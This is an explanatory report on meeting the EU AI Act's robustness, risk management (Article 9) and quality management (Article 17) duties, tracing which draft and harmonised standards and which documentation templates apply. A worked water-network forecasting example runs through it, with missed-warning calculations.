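Some providers can meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15 through a different law. The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets security requirements for products with digital elements. Under the new Article 42(3) of the AI Act, a high-risk system counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it falls within the scope of the Cyber Resilience Act and meets the conditions in Article 12(1) of that law. The European Parliament and Council summarise those conditions in the recitals:

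1. The system and the manufacturer's processes meet the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act.
2. The EU declaration of conformity issued under that law covers the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15.

The rule already existed in the Cyber Resilience Act, and the Omnibus repeated it in the AI Act to make it more visible. Under the second condition, if the water company's declaration covered its servers and software updates but not manipulated training data, the company would still have to deal with that threat under Article 15. The route also does not change the accuracy and robustness duties.

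A similar rule in Article 42(2) applies to certificates under the Cybersecurity Act of 2019, a separate law from the Cyber Resilience Act. European standards supporting the Cyber Resilience Act have begun to appear, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

Makers of regulated products may get further relief. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where it will limit duties, including those in Articles 9 to 15, because product laws in Section A of Annex I already give equal or better protection. Until then, a medical device company should assume that all of Article 15 will apply.

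### The draft standards

The European Commission requested separate specifications for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Only the cybersecurity standard has a public draft.

| Subject | Planned standard | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | EN 18229-4 | No draft listed as of August 2026 |
| Robustness | EN 18229-5 | No draft listed as of August 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | EN 18282 | Public enquiry opened on 7 May 2026, with publication forecast for 12 January 2027 |

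DIN's project pages for the *AI trustworthiness framework* show that work on the robustness and accuracy parts began only on 4 August 2026. Part 2 of the series was originally meant to cover both subjects, and AESIA's guide still refers providers to that part. But Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a list published in Luxembourg in July, gives the subject of Part 2 as transparency. DIN still lists the Part 2 draft under the old title, "Accuracy and robustness", but its summary describes transparency, so the draft probably wouldn't help a provider with stress tests.

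The finished standards may not set pass marks either. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page describes the accuracy standard as "not specific to any particular sector". *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that this general approach doesn't suit robustness, because robustness depends on what aspect of performance should stay stable, what disturbances the system must withstand, and where it operates. The paper proposes several layers of standards that account for the use, the data and the model. Schnurr similarly recommends guidance for each area of risk, with agreed metrics, test procedures and perhaps shared test data.

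A good robustness card already answers the questions in *Lost in Vagueness* for one model. The water company's card sets limits for forecast error and interval coverage when a sensor is slightly wrong. Without a standard for water systems, however, the company would still have to defend its chosen limits of 0.08 bar and 85%.

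## How much of the risk management duty can the card carry?

The water company could defend its limits of 0.08 bar and 85% by showing what happens to people when the model fails to meet them. Working this out is part of risk management under Article 9, and Article 8 obliges providers to take the risk management system into account when meeting the other requirements. A provider that doesn't know what harm its errors cause will struggle to argue that its accuracy is "appropriate" under Article 15.

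The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. In Osborne Clarke's mark-up of the amended text, Article 9 describes a loop that the provider must repeat throughout the system's life:

1. Identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when customers use the system as intended.
2. Estimate and evaluate the risks, both in intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse.
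3. Evaluate any other risks that come to light through post-market monitoring.
4. Adopt measures against the risks.
5. Judge whether the residual risk is acceptable, for each hazard and for the system as a whole.

A robustness card helps mainly with the second step, and its tests can also help the provider choose measures in the fourth. It helps little or not at all with the other steps.

Article 9(3) limits the loop to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The water company therefore doesn't have to deal with earthquakes that break pipes. A control room with too few staff at night is a harder case, because the company can't hire operators for the city but can state in the instructions how many the system needs.

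### Finding out what could go wrong

The draft European standard on AI risk management, prEN 18228, has some useful vocabulary for the first step. iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, a catalogue page with a long extract from the draft, includes its definitions. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation is one in which a hazard can reach people, property or the environment. For the water system, one chain of events might be:

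- **Hazard:** a pressure sensor reads 2% too high.
- **Scenario:** the real pressure falls, but the model forecasts a safe level and the control room gets no warning.
- **Hazardous situation:** dirty groundwater enters a pipe that supplies homes.
- **Harm:** residents become ill.

The card covers the faulty sensor and its effect on the forecast, but nothing after that. Its scenario catalogue lists sensor faults, so it is a reasonable place to start looking for hazards. But the engineers compiled it by thinking about data, and some hazards don't appear in the data. For example, an operator who has had ten false alarms in a week may ignore the next alarm.

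Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, make a similar point about software that predicts equipment failures. The prediction has little direct effect. The risk depends on how operators interpret it, how maintenance schedules change in response and how false alarms affect trust. To find such hazards, the water company would have to talk to operators, read reports of past incidents and go through the seven steps of its system, from the sensors to the operator, asking what happens if each one fails.

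The provider must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which Article 3 defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. A utility might trust the warnings so much that it runs its network closer to the pressure limits to save energy. It might also connect the forecasts directly to an automatic pump controller, with no operator in between. The card's intended use field could rule out both uses, but it has no place for their likelihood or consequences. Forbidding automatic pump control in the card doesn't prevent it, so the provider may decide to block the connection in software.

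Article 9(9) adds a duty to consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or, as appropriate, other vulnerable groups. Contaminated water is more dangerous to babies than to most adults, so a missed warning could be much worse in a district with a maternity hospital than in an industrial estate. The draft standard defines vulnerability broadly, including people who depend on an AI system's decisions for their livelihood and temporary circumstances such as losing a job. On that definition, a large share of the applicants the CV-sorting software handles are vulnerable. The IARC has no field for likely harm to children or other vulnerable groups.

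### From a miss rate to a risk

Suppose the water company adds missed warnings to the metrics on its card. The engineers run the model twice on the same 1,000 simulated dangerous events. It misses 3 events with accurate sensors and 40 with a 2% sensor offset.

To combine these figures, the company needs to know how often the offset occurs. Some utilities skip recalibrations, and the company estimates from maintenance records that a 2% offset is present 5% of the time. If dangerous events are equally likely with and without the offset, the average is:

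0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 40 = 4.85 missed events per 1,000

The company then considers a cross-check that compares two sensors at each point. If they disagree, the system stops using the model and switches to a fixed alarm, which sounds whenever either sensor gets close to the safe limits. The cross-check catches 90% of offsets, and the fixed alarm misses 3 events per 1,000. While an offset is present, the system now misses:

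0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 40 = 6.7 events per 1,000

The new overall average is:

0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 6.7 ≈ 3.2 missed events per 1,000

Most of the inputs come from outside the card:

| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| 3 missed per 1,000 with accurate sensors | Robustness card |
| 40 missed per 1,000 at a 2% offset | Robustness card |
| Offset present 5% of the time | Customers' maintenance records |
| Cross-check catches 90% of offsets | A separate test of the cross-check |
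| Fixed alarm misses 3 per 1,000 | A separate test of the alarm |
| Harm per missed event | Water engineers and public health experts |
| Whether 3.2 is acceptable | The company's management |

The 5% is probably the weakest number, because it is a share of time and the calculation needs the share of dangerous events that happen while a sensor is wrong. For example, if frost both disturbs sensors and bursts pipes, a fifth of all dangerous events might fall in the 5% of the time when readings are wrong. The next table shows how much this matters.

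| Share of dangerous events with a 2% offset | Missed per 1,000 without the cross-check | Missed per 1,000 with the cross-check |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| 5% | 4.85 | 3.2 |
| 20% | 10.4 | 3.7 |

The cross-check hardly seems worth buying at 1%, but at 20% it prevents nearly two thirds of the misses. It also makes the result much less sensitive to a number the company doesn't know well, which may be a better reason to buy it than the fall from 4.85 to 3.2. A full calculation would also include the other offsets on the card's severity curve and an estimate of how common each one is.

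The card still doesn't show how severe the harm would be. If a large city has 50 dangerous events a year, 4.85 misses per 1,000 is about one missed event every four years, and 3.2 is about one every six. The card counts each as one miss, whether the event is a burst pipe under a field or contaminated drinking water in a hospital.

Bisconti and Galisai warn that it is hard to estimate how likely hazards are for new kinds of model. They suggest analysing scenarios based on known types of failure and, where nobody knows the right threshold, releasing the system in stages with close monitoring. The water company could start with one district that keeps its old alarms, and use what it learns there to replace the 5% with a better figure.

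### Choosing measures and accepting what is left

Article 9(5) requires the provider to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, add controls where appropriate for risks it can't eliminate, and give deployers the required information and, where appropriate, training. For the sensor problem, these measures could be a more accurate sensor, the cross-check, and an instruction to recalibrate every six months. A company that only wrote the instruction would be relying on the weakest measure, because its own records show that some utilities skip recalibrations.

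A provider would find it hard to argue that it must evaluate misuse but needn't do anything about it. Article 9(2)(d) requires measures against the risks identified in the first step, which concerns intended use only, but Article 9(5) requires the provider to eliminate or reduce the risks it has identified and evaluated under the whole of paragraph 2.

Measures can also create new risks. The fixed alarm sounds before the pressure becomes dangerous, so it will produce more false alarms than the model does. Operators may slow the pumps when they shouldn't or stop paying attention. The company needs to test the complete system with the cross-check installed, ideally with real operators.

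The provider must then judge whether the residual risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. Suppose late radio data causes another 2 misses per 1,000, and operators ignore 4 correct warnings per 1,000. The company might accept each of these rates on its own, along with the 3.2 per 1,000 from sensor offsets, but together they come to about 9 per 1,000, nearly three times the figure for sensor offsets alone.

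Even if the total risk were acceptable, the company would still have to reduce risks as far as technically feasible. It would therefore need its record of rejected improvements, such as more accurate sensors, and should add who accepted the remaining risk and why. A card could refer to that record, but an engineer filling in test results is usually the wrong person to decide whether to accept that risk.

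### Fixing the limits before the test

The card is most useful for the testing rules in Article 9(6) to (8). The provider must test the system to identify the best risk management measures and to make sure it performs consistently for its intended purpose and meets the Act's other requirements. It must do this at suitable points during development, and in any case before the system goes on the market or into service. The tests may include real-world testing under Article 60, such as a trial in one city's control room.

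The provider must use metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. The IARC encourages developers to set limits in advance, and the stress tests produce the results to compare with them. But a reader of the finished card can't tell whether the developer set the limits before seeing the results. An engineer could have seen 86% coverage and then set the limit at 85%. A dated test plan would show which came first, and the draft standard defines a test plan as a written document in the provider's risk management file.

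The Act doesn't define a probabilistic threshold. Interval coverage of at least 85% seems to qualify, but a mean error of 0.08 bar is more doubtful. A sensible threshold would also account for the size of the test. Suppose the company had set a limit of 5 missed events per 1,000 when the sensors are accurate. The model missed 3 out of 1,000, but this wouldn't show that it meets the limit, because the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.6 to 8.7 per 1,000. At the same miss rate, the company would need to test about 5,000 events to bring the top of the interval just under 5.

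Simulating 5,000 events takes little compute, but more simulations only reduce the uncertainty due to chance. If the simulated bursts are easier to detect than real ones, the company's answer will be wrong even if it is very precise.

### Putting the risks on the card

A card can include risk management information. *AI Cards* (Golpayegani, Hupont and colleagues, 2024) presents a card that summarizes an AI system's technical details, context of use and risks for one intended use. Its example is software that monitors students during exams. Its list of what a provider should document under Article 9 includes each risk's likelihood, severity, sources, consequences and impacts. The IARC is useful for studying one source of risk, a change in the data, but has no fields for likelihood or severity.

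An AI Card also has a machine-readable version, based on the AI Risk Ontology (AIRO), which the group developed earlier. An ontology defines types of things and the relations between them, and this one lets software connect a risk with its source, its consequences and the measures against it.

A record of this kind for the water system could link the sensor offset to missed warnings, missed warnings to contaminated water, and the cross-check to the offset. If the manufacturer stopped making the second sensor, the company could search for every risk that depended on the cross-check. It would find that its estimate had to go from 3.2 misses per 1,000 back to 4.85. With only a robustness card, someone would have to remember which risks depended on the cross-check.

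The format from Golpayegani and colleagues cites the Commission's original proposal for the Act, because the final text wasn't yet out. AIRO also draws on the ISO 31000 family of risk standards. They acknowledge that these standards differ from the Act in fundamental ways, so they expect to update AIRO once European standards are available. Software can check that every risk has an entry for likelihood, but not whether an entry of "low" is correct.

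### Whose risk is it?

ISO/IEC 23894, an international standard on AI risk management that Europe has adopted, differs most clearly from the Act's approach. CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024) describes the standard as guidance for organisations that develop, produce, deploy or use AI. Golpayegani and colleagues note that it defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, with no reference to harm to individuals. They cite an assessment published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre that found the standard insufficient for Article 9.

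Suppose the cross-check would cost the water company €200,000, and its lawyers expect missed warnings to cost it €50,000 in compensation. If the company considers only the risk to itself, it could reasonably leave the cross-check out. Under the Act, the €50,000 doesn't matter because the relevant risk is that residents become ill. ISO/IEC 23894 lets a company consider residents, but its definition of risk doesn't require the company to start with them.

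This helps explain why Europe is writing its own standard. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reported that the European committee had declined to develop the risk management standard jointly with ISO/IEC because of the specific European context. The resulting draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), or prEN 18228, follows the approach of product safety, uses the Act's definition of risk, and expressly excludes managing the risks that organisations themselves face. It takes its definition of a risk management file from EN ISO 14971, which makers of medical devices already use. Article 9(10) allows companies with risk management duties under other EU laws to combine the procedures.

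The draft also counts interference with fundamental rights as harm, even if the person loses nothing or never finds out. If the CV-sorting software wrongly rejects an applicant because of a career gap caused by illness, that discrimination would count as harm even if she gets a better job the next day. Miss rates are a poor guide to whether such interference is acceptable. The draft distinguishes qualified rights, which the law lets others limit under certain conditions, from absolute rights, which nobody may limit. A company can't justify violating an absolute right by showing that it happens only 3.2 times per 1,000. The contents list in DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) includes a separate annex on fundamental rights, with a part on setting criteria for acceptable interference.

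The draft's scope states that providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but that the standard "does not specify acceptable risk levels". This may be the most important sentence in the draft for the water company, because following the standard would give it a method for deciding whether the 3.2 is acceptable but no number to compare it with. Bisconti and Galisai think this is unavoidable in a general standard, and they want additional standards to set thresholds for each sector.

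The draft isn't final. According to ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), the committee completed it in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission with a revised scope. CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* reported that the public enquiry ran from 7 May 2026 to the end of July. DIN held a further German consultation from 11 September to 11 November. In October, the European Parliament's research service listed the quality management standard as the only one published so far. iTeh Standards gives 30 March 2027 as the planned publication date for prEN 18228, about eight months before the rules for Annex III systems start to apply.

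Companies that already follow ISO/IEC 23894 can keep their risk registers and review meetings while they wait, but they should add to the register who could get hurt, how badly and how often. The water company, for example, would have to replace an entry such as "sensor drift could damage our reputation" with one about contaminated water, and include the card's figures of 3 and 40 as part of the evidence.

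## How much of the quality management duty can the card carry?

Article 17 requires every provider to have a quality management system with thirteen elements. Risk management is one of them, and the others range from design to staffing. The provider must document every element as "written policies, procedures and instructions". A model card is none of these, because it reports results and gives no directions.

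A card can still be useful to a quality management system, both as evidence that somebody followed a procedure and as the standard form that staff must complete under a procedure. The table lists one of three verdicts on the water company's robustness card for each element.

| Element of Article 17(1) | Role of the card | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Compliance strategy, including conformity assessment and the management of modifications | Evidence | A new card for each version shows that engineers retested the model |
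| (b) Design, design control and design verification | Evidence | The card compares results with limits from the design stage |
| (c) Development, quality control and quality assurance | Evidence | Cards for successive versions show checks during development |
| (d) Examination, testing and validation, and how often | Standard form | The procedure can require a completed card after each round of model tests |
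| (e) Technical specifications and standards | Irrelevant | No field for them |
| (f) Data management | Evidence | Data identifiers and missing-value counts show that engineers checked the data |
| (g) Risk management system | Evidence | Stress-test results feed into the risk estimates |
| (h) Post-market monitoring | Evidence | A card based on customers' data shows that somebody checked the model in use |
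| (i) Reporting of serious incidents | Irrelevant | No reporting steps or contacts |
| (j) Communication with authorities, customers and others | Irrelevant | The company can send out the card, but the card doesn't settle who answers questions |
| (k) Record-keeping | Evidence | A complete series of cards shows that the company keeps its results |
| (l) Resources, including security of supply | Irrelevant | No field for staff, equipment or suppliers |
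| (m) Accountability framework | Irrelevant | The card names the provider, but no manager or engineer |

Of the thirteen elements, the card is evidence for seven, could be the standard form for one and is irrelevant to five. Small additions would change some of these verdicts. For example, a line naming the standards behind each test would make the card evidence for (e). Even with such additions, the card would not be sufficient on its own for any element, because the written procedure and the responsible person would still be missing.

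### Testing

Element (d) suits the card best. The quality management guide from AESIA (2025) specifies what a test record should contain:

- the versions of the data and the model
- the expected results and the actual results
- whether the model passed
- how critical the problem is, if it failed
- a reference to the earlier failed test and the fix, if this test follows one

The water company's card covers the first three lines, since its stress-test table compares each result with a limit, but the table would need two more columns to cover the last two. The card shows that the model failed at a sensor offset of 2%, but not whether the company regarded this as a reason to stop the release or as a problem for the maintenance manual.

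The procedure also has to fix how often the company tests, and a rough calculation can help. Suppose a new pumping station changes the pressure patterns in a city with 50 dangerous events a year, and the model now misses 40 events per 1,000 where it used to miss 3. The extra misses come to:

50 × (40 − 3) / 1,000 = 1.85 a year

If the change is equally likely to happen at any time between two tests, the company will discover it, on average, half an interval after it happens.

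| Time between tests | Average time to discovery | Extra missed events before discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 6 months | 0.93 |
| 3 months | 1.5 months | 0.23 |
| 1 month | 2 weeks | 0.08 |

Testing quarterly instead of yearly prevents most of the extra misses, and testing monthly prevents few more. The calculation assumes each test uses recent readings. If engineers reran the stress tests on the archived data behind the original card, they would get the original results however much the city had changed. The procedure therefore has to specify which data to use as well as when to test.

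A series of cards shows how often the provider tests its system, which a single card cannot do, and that record can count against the provider. If the procedure calls for quarterly tests and the only cards are from January and November, an auditor will see that the company skipped some.

AESIA also recommends separate teams for development and testing, whatever the size of the company, but the IARC protocol assigns the whole job to the developer. A provider could have a second engineer rerun the tests before signing the card, which shouldn't take long because the protocol already stores the random seeds, code versions and data identifiers. A rerun wouldn't reveal a badly chosen scenario, so the second engineer should also review the scenario catalogue.

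### What the other elements need

Under element (a), AESIA wants providers to distinguish between substantial modifications, non-substantial modifications and modifications planned in advance. Every modification should go through the same types of quality control as the original system. If the water company retrains its model, a new card is good evidence of the change. But redesigning the alarm screen doesn't alter the model, so the card stays the same. A company that used its cards as a change log would have no record of the new screen, even if operators had started to overlook warnings on it.

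During design and development (points (b) and (c)), the provider should be able to show that its robustness criteria come from the system's purpose and its risk plan. AESIA suggests tracking this with MLOps tools, which record each step of a model's development and release. The IARC's machine-readable export could feed its results into such a tool. For data management, the guide asks for the responsibilities, tools, evidence and review criteria behind each process, and the card could supply some of the evidence.

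Incident reporting depends much more on people. Suppose the system misses a burst main in one city on a Saturday night, and nine other cities use the same version. AESIA wants the provider to have documented four things beforehand:

1. who is responsible for notifying the authorities
2. how staff record the incident and preserve the evidence
3. who resolves the problem
4. who tells the other customers, through which channel, and whether they must notify anyone themselves

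Article 73 gives the provider no more than two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure after becoming aware of it. The card might later help investigators check whether the readings were inside the operating range, but the provider needs to decide before any incident who has the authority to contact the regulator.

AESIA bases its advice about resources on ISO 9001, the general international standard for quality management. The advice covers people, infrastructure, the working environment (including lighting and noise), measuring equipment and the organisation's knowledge. It includes nothing specific on security of supply, which Article 17 expressly mentions. The water company would need its own plan in case the radio network's operator went out of business or the manufacturer of its sensors stopped making them.

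The guide's table of example roles for the accountability framework assigns the compliance strategy to someone with legal training, incident reporting to the quality manager and post-market monitoring to the quality assurance team. Responsibilities should also appear in job descriptions. The table puts the chief data officer in charge of risk management, but the more detailed text suggests a chief risk officer, which seems better because a data officer would be judging risks that come partly from their own department's data.

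### The first harmonised standard

AESIA dated its guide 10 December 2025, before the quality management standard was finished. The standard is now available as EN 18286:2026. The guide's opening pages wrongly give its number as prEN 18228, which is the draft standard on risk management, but the reference list has the right number.

The dates are also easy to confuse:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
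| June | CEN and CENELEC approve the standard |
| 12 July | They formally adopt it |
| 23 July | BSI, the British standards body, publishes the UK edition |
| 14 October | The standard becomes applicable as a harmonised standard, through Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 |
| 19 October | The Commission announces the reference in the Official Journal |

CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* gives the approval date, and Digital Policy Alert, a database of policy changes, gives the adoption and application dates. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), an article from the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es, reports the Commission's announcement.

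The gap between July and October matters because a standard has no special legal effect until its reference is in the Official Journal, as the Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* explains. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) described the standard as "providing presumption of conformity" in July, nearly three months too early. The mistake probably did no harm, since the earliest high-risk duties start in December 2027, but a provider should check the Official Journal before relying on similar announcements about future standards.

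### How the standard is organised

CEN sent a public draft to its national members for comment in October 2025, and the Slovenian standards institute issued its edition in January 2026. The draft covers the quality management system, management responsibility, planning, support, product realisation, operation and performance evaluation. The table matches seven of the draft's more detailed clauses with the Act by subject.

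| Clause in the draft | Related duty | Possible use of a robustness card |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 Documented information | Article 17(1)(k) | One of the records to keep under control |
| 8.4 Verification and validation | Article 17(1)(b) and (d) | Form for the model's test results |
| 8.5 Data management | Article 17(1)(f) | Summary of the data checks |
| 8.7 Product documentation | Article 11 | Source for parts of the technical documentation |
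| 9.3 Changes to AI systems | Article 17(1)(a) | New card for each version of the model |
| 9.4 Post-market monitoring | Article 17(1)(h) | Baseline for later results |
| 9.5 Reporting serious incidents | Article 17(1)(i) | None |

The published edition numbers some clauses differently from the draft and has no separate clauses on environmental sustainability or improvement, as the draft had. Providers should take their references from the published edition.

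The draft covers data management in less than a page, so a provider will need the planned standard on datasets for the details. It has about two pages each on suppliers, changes and post-market monitoring. It also has clauses on nonconformities, meaning failures to meet a requirement, and on regular reviews of the whole system. Article 17 doesn't list either as a separate element, but a quality system could hardly work without them. For example, if the water model fails one of its limits, somebody has to record the failure and decide what to do about it.

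In the draft's introduction, "quality" means compliance with all the requirements of the AI Act that apply to providers. Customers could love the water company's product, but its quality in this sense could still be poor because nobody had written a procedure for reporting incidents.

### What the presumption covers

The standard's legal effect is more modest than the sentence CEN-CENELEC introduced it with, "This standard changes everything." Annex ZA lists the provisions of the Act that the standard's clauses correspond to, and following the standard gives no presumption of conformity with anything outside that list. At least one compliance vendor tells customers that the presumption covers only Article 17(1) and the first sentence of Article 11(1), which requires the provider to draw up the technical documentation before sale and keep it up to date. A provider should check this claim against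 Annex ZA and the Commission's decision before relying on it.

A narrow list would fit the standard's purpose. According to *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, by adamleonsmith, the drafters designed the standard to address Article 17 comprehensively. The standard requires a company to have a process for testing its model, but doesn't specify whether a mean error of 0.08 bar is good enough for a city's water supply.

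The legal basis for the presumption is slightly awkward. The European Commission's *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act* describes Article 40(1) as giving a presumption of conformity with Articles 9 to 15, which set requirements for the system. Article 17 isn't included because it sets a duty for the provider. But in July 2026 the European Union added a passage to Article 40(2) that refers to a presumption of conformity with the requirements "or obligations" in Sections 2 and 3 of Chapter III, and Article 17 is in Section 3. So lawmakers seem to have assumed that a standard can give a presumption for Article 17. The Commission presumably agreed, or it would have had little reason to cite a standard about quality management.

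The presumption helps only a provider that follows the standard in its daily work. If the provider's procedure requires a card every quarter and two cards are missing, an inspector has good reason to doubt that anyone follows the procedure.

### Why an ISO certificate isn't enough

Many companies are already certified to ISO 9001 or to ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI. Both overlap with EN 18286 but have different aims.

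| | ISO 9001 | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meant for | Any organisation | Organisations that develop, provide or use AI | Providers of AI systems, mainly high-risk ones |
| Main aim | Consistent products and satisfied customers | Responsible management of AI | Compliance with the AI Act |
| Presumption under the AI Act | None | None | For the provisions listed in Annex ZA |

Neither ISO standard gives a presumption of conformity with the Act, because the Commission hasn't cited either of them in the Official Journal for this purpose. A certification body can confirm that a company meets one of these standards, but it can't give the standard that legal effect.

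There are also practical reasons for the distinction. A company that only uses other people's AI can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001 without ever having designed or tested a high-risk system. ISO 9001 applies to bakeries as well as software firms, and has no rules on reporting AI incidents to a regulator or checking data for bias.

A water company already certified to ISO 9001 or ISO/IEC 42001 could keep much of its document control, staff training and internal audits. The draft of EN 18286 has one annex that matches its clauses with ISO 9001 and another that matches them with ISO/IEC 42001, and the company could work through these to find what is missing. Switching standards would not by itself require changes to a robustness card from the existing system, but it might require changes to the procedure behind the card.

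### Relief for smaller firms

Amended Article 17(2) requires the provider to implement the thirteen elements in proportion to its size, and now mentions small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), start-ups and small mid-caps. An SME has fewer than 250 employees and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. A small mid-cap exceeds the SME limits but has fewer than 750 employees and stays within a higher set of financial limits.

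Article 63 goes further, letting some firms comply with certain elements of the quality management system in a simplified way. The Omnibus extended this option from microenterprises to all SMEs, provided they have no "partner" or "linked" enterprises. AESIA's guide still describes the old rule.

| Type of provider | Thirteen elements in proportion to size | Simplified elements under Article 63 |
|---|---|---|
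| Independent SME | Yes | Yes |
| SME with a partner or linked enterprise | Yes | No |
| Small mid-cap | Yes | No |
| Larger company | Yes | No |

The condition about partners could exclude a fair number of start-ups. Under the EU's definition, another company usually becomes a partner once it holds 25% of the capital or voting rights. If a sensor manufacturer bought 30% of the water company, the water company could no longer use Article 63, even if it had only 20 employees. Venture capital funds and some other investors can normally hold more than 25% without counting as partners, as long as they don't control the firm.

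The Commission has to write guidelines on which elements firms may simplify. Until it does, a small firm has no official list, so it is safer to rely on Article 17(2). A company with 12 employees could put its testing procedure on one page and give several roles to the same person. AESIA accepts that a small firm's AI system manager may be in charge of both data and risk. But the company would still need all thirteen elements, and its one-page procedure would have to cover the same points as a large company's manual.

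Neither article lowers the requirements for the AI system. Article 17(2) requires every provider to keep the "degree of rigour" and level of protection needed for compliance. Under Article 63(2), which the Omnibus left unchanged, simplification doesn't exempt anyone from the rest of the Act, including the duties on risk management, data, robustness, monitoring and incident reporting. The water model's small developer must therefore stress-test it as strictly as a large company would, since contaminated groundwater that the model misses is equally dangerous in either case.

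### Adding to an existing quality system

Companies in some sectors, such as medical devices, already need a quality management system under other EU laws. Article 17(3) lets them add the AI Act's elements to that system instead of running a second one. Medical device makers commonly follow ISO 13485, a quality management standard for their industry. The draft of EN 18286 recommends building its requirements into companies' existing quality management processes.

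A company that sells software that finds skin cancer in photographs would probably already have procedures for design control, suppliers and complaints. It could attach a model card to its existing test procedure. It would also have to check whether those procedures cover the AI Act's particular concerns, such as how people labelled the photographs and whether the software works equally well on darker skin. The draft has an annex on consulting affected people about fundamental rights, which may be new to a medical device maker.

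The Omnibus made outside scrutiny of these combined systems explicit. Under the amended Article 43(3), conformity assessment for products in Section A of Annex I, including medical devices, must also cover the quality management system that Article 17 requires. The same paragraph applies the parts of Annex VII on examining that system and on later surveillance, including periodic audits. An auditor who finds a well-designed card can ask to see the procedure that produced it, and then ask the engineer who signed it whether the work followed that procedure.

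Under Article 17(4), banks and other financial institutions that comply with the EU's rules on their internal governance count as having a quality management system, except for risk management, post-market monitoring and the reporting of serious incidents. A bank that develops its own credit-scoring system must still meet those three duties under the AI Act. A card with results for each group of applicants would be useful evidence for the first two. For incident reporting, the bank would need a procedure and a responsible person, just like the water company.

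## Do documentation templates written for the AI Act cover more?

A robustness card such as the IARC covers one trained model, so it leaves much of the technical documentation to other documents. Four research groups have designed broader templates with the AI Act in mind:

- Brajovic, Wagner and colleagues (2023), in *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI*, proposed four cards that follow an AI application from the first idea to daily operation.
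- Hupont, Fernández-Llorca and colleagues (2024), in *Use case cards*, proposed a card about what a system is for and whom it affects.
- Golpayegani and colleagues designed AI Cards, which summarise one intended use of a system for readers who may not be engineers.
- Lucaj and colleagues designed TechOps, a set of three linked templates for data, models and applications.

| Template | What one document describes | Main fields | Trial |
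|---|---|---|---|
| Brajovic and colleagues | One application, on four cards | Use case and risks, data, model, operation | Three use cases, with one invented example published |
| Use case cards | One use of a system | Purpose, users, people affected, inputs, outputs, misuse, type of product, safety role, application area | Five example cards and 11 experts |
| AI Cards | One use of a system | Nine sections, including components, human involvement, risks and quality | One invented example and 23 students |
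| TechOps | One dataset, one model or one application | Origin and labelling of data; training and tests; deployment, risks and oversight | Three worked examples and 15 interviews |

Only TechOps uses the final text of the Act. The other three groups worked from drafts, so their article numbers are unreliable. For example, Brajovic and colleagues cite Article 61 for post-market monitoring, which is now in Article 72.

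### How much of Annex IV they reach

The next table gives a rough verdict for each of the nine points of Annex IV, assuming the water company completed every field. "Yes" means the template has a place for everything the point requires, and "partly" means it has a place for some of it.

| Point of Annex IV | Brajovic and colleagues | Use case cards | AI Cards | TechOps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. General description | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
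| 2. Development, data and testing | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| 3. Capabilities, limits and oversight | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| 4. Why the metrics are suitable | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 5. Risk management | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| 6. Changes over time | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| 7. Standards | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| 8. Declaration of conformity | No | No | No | Yes |
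| 9. Monitoring after sale | Partly | No | No | Partly |

TechOps covers all nine points, the 2023 cards cover eight, and the IARC covers five. So templates written for the Act can cover more, although use case cards cover only three points because they have a narrower purpose.

### Four cards and a bicycle factory

The cards from Brajovic and colleagues have some useful fields that the Act doesn't require. The use case card has a row for explaining why a simpler method, perhaps without AI, wouldn't be good enough. Certification bodies suggested this row in discussions with the group. Another row covers past incidents in similar applications, and every card has a section on involving the people the system affects.

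The operation card is the most useful addition for the water company. For each component, it records the risk, how often someone checks it, who is responsible and what to do in an emergency. The company could fill in a line for the radio network and another for the alarm rule. But the group deliberately left out company governance, so the cards can't describe a whole quality management system.

The group tried its approach on three use cases. It kept its industrial partner's application confidential and published an invented example instead, a factory that makes 5,000 carbon-fibre bicycle frames a year. In the first year, workers inspected every frame by hand and found 300 defective ones. A camera system will later examine each frame, and workers will check only those it flags. The factory will also put one frame in 100 through a CT scanner.

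The system has to catch more than 99% of defects, and more than 90% of its warnings have to be right. If it only just met both targets and the factory again produced 300 defective frames, the result would be:

- defects caught: 0.99 × 300 = 297
- defects missed: 300 − 297 = 3
- frames flagged for a manual check: 297 / 0.9 = 330

The scanner would probably miss all three remaining defects, because it examines only 1% of frames. About three customers a year could therefore get a frame that might break while they are riding.

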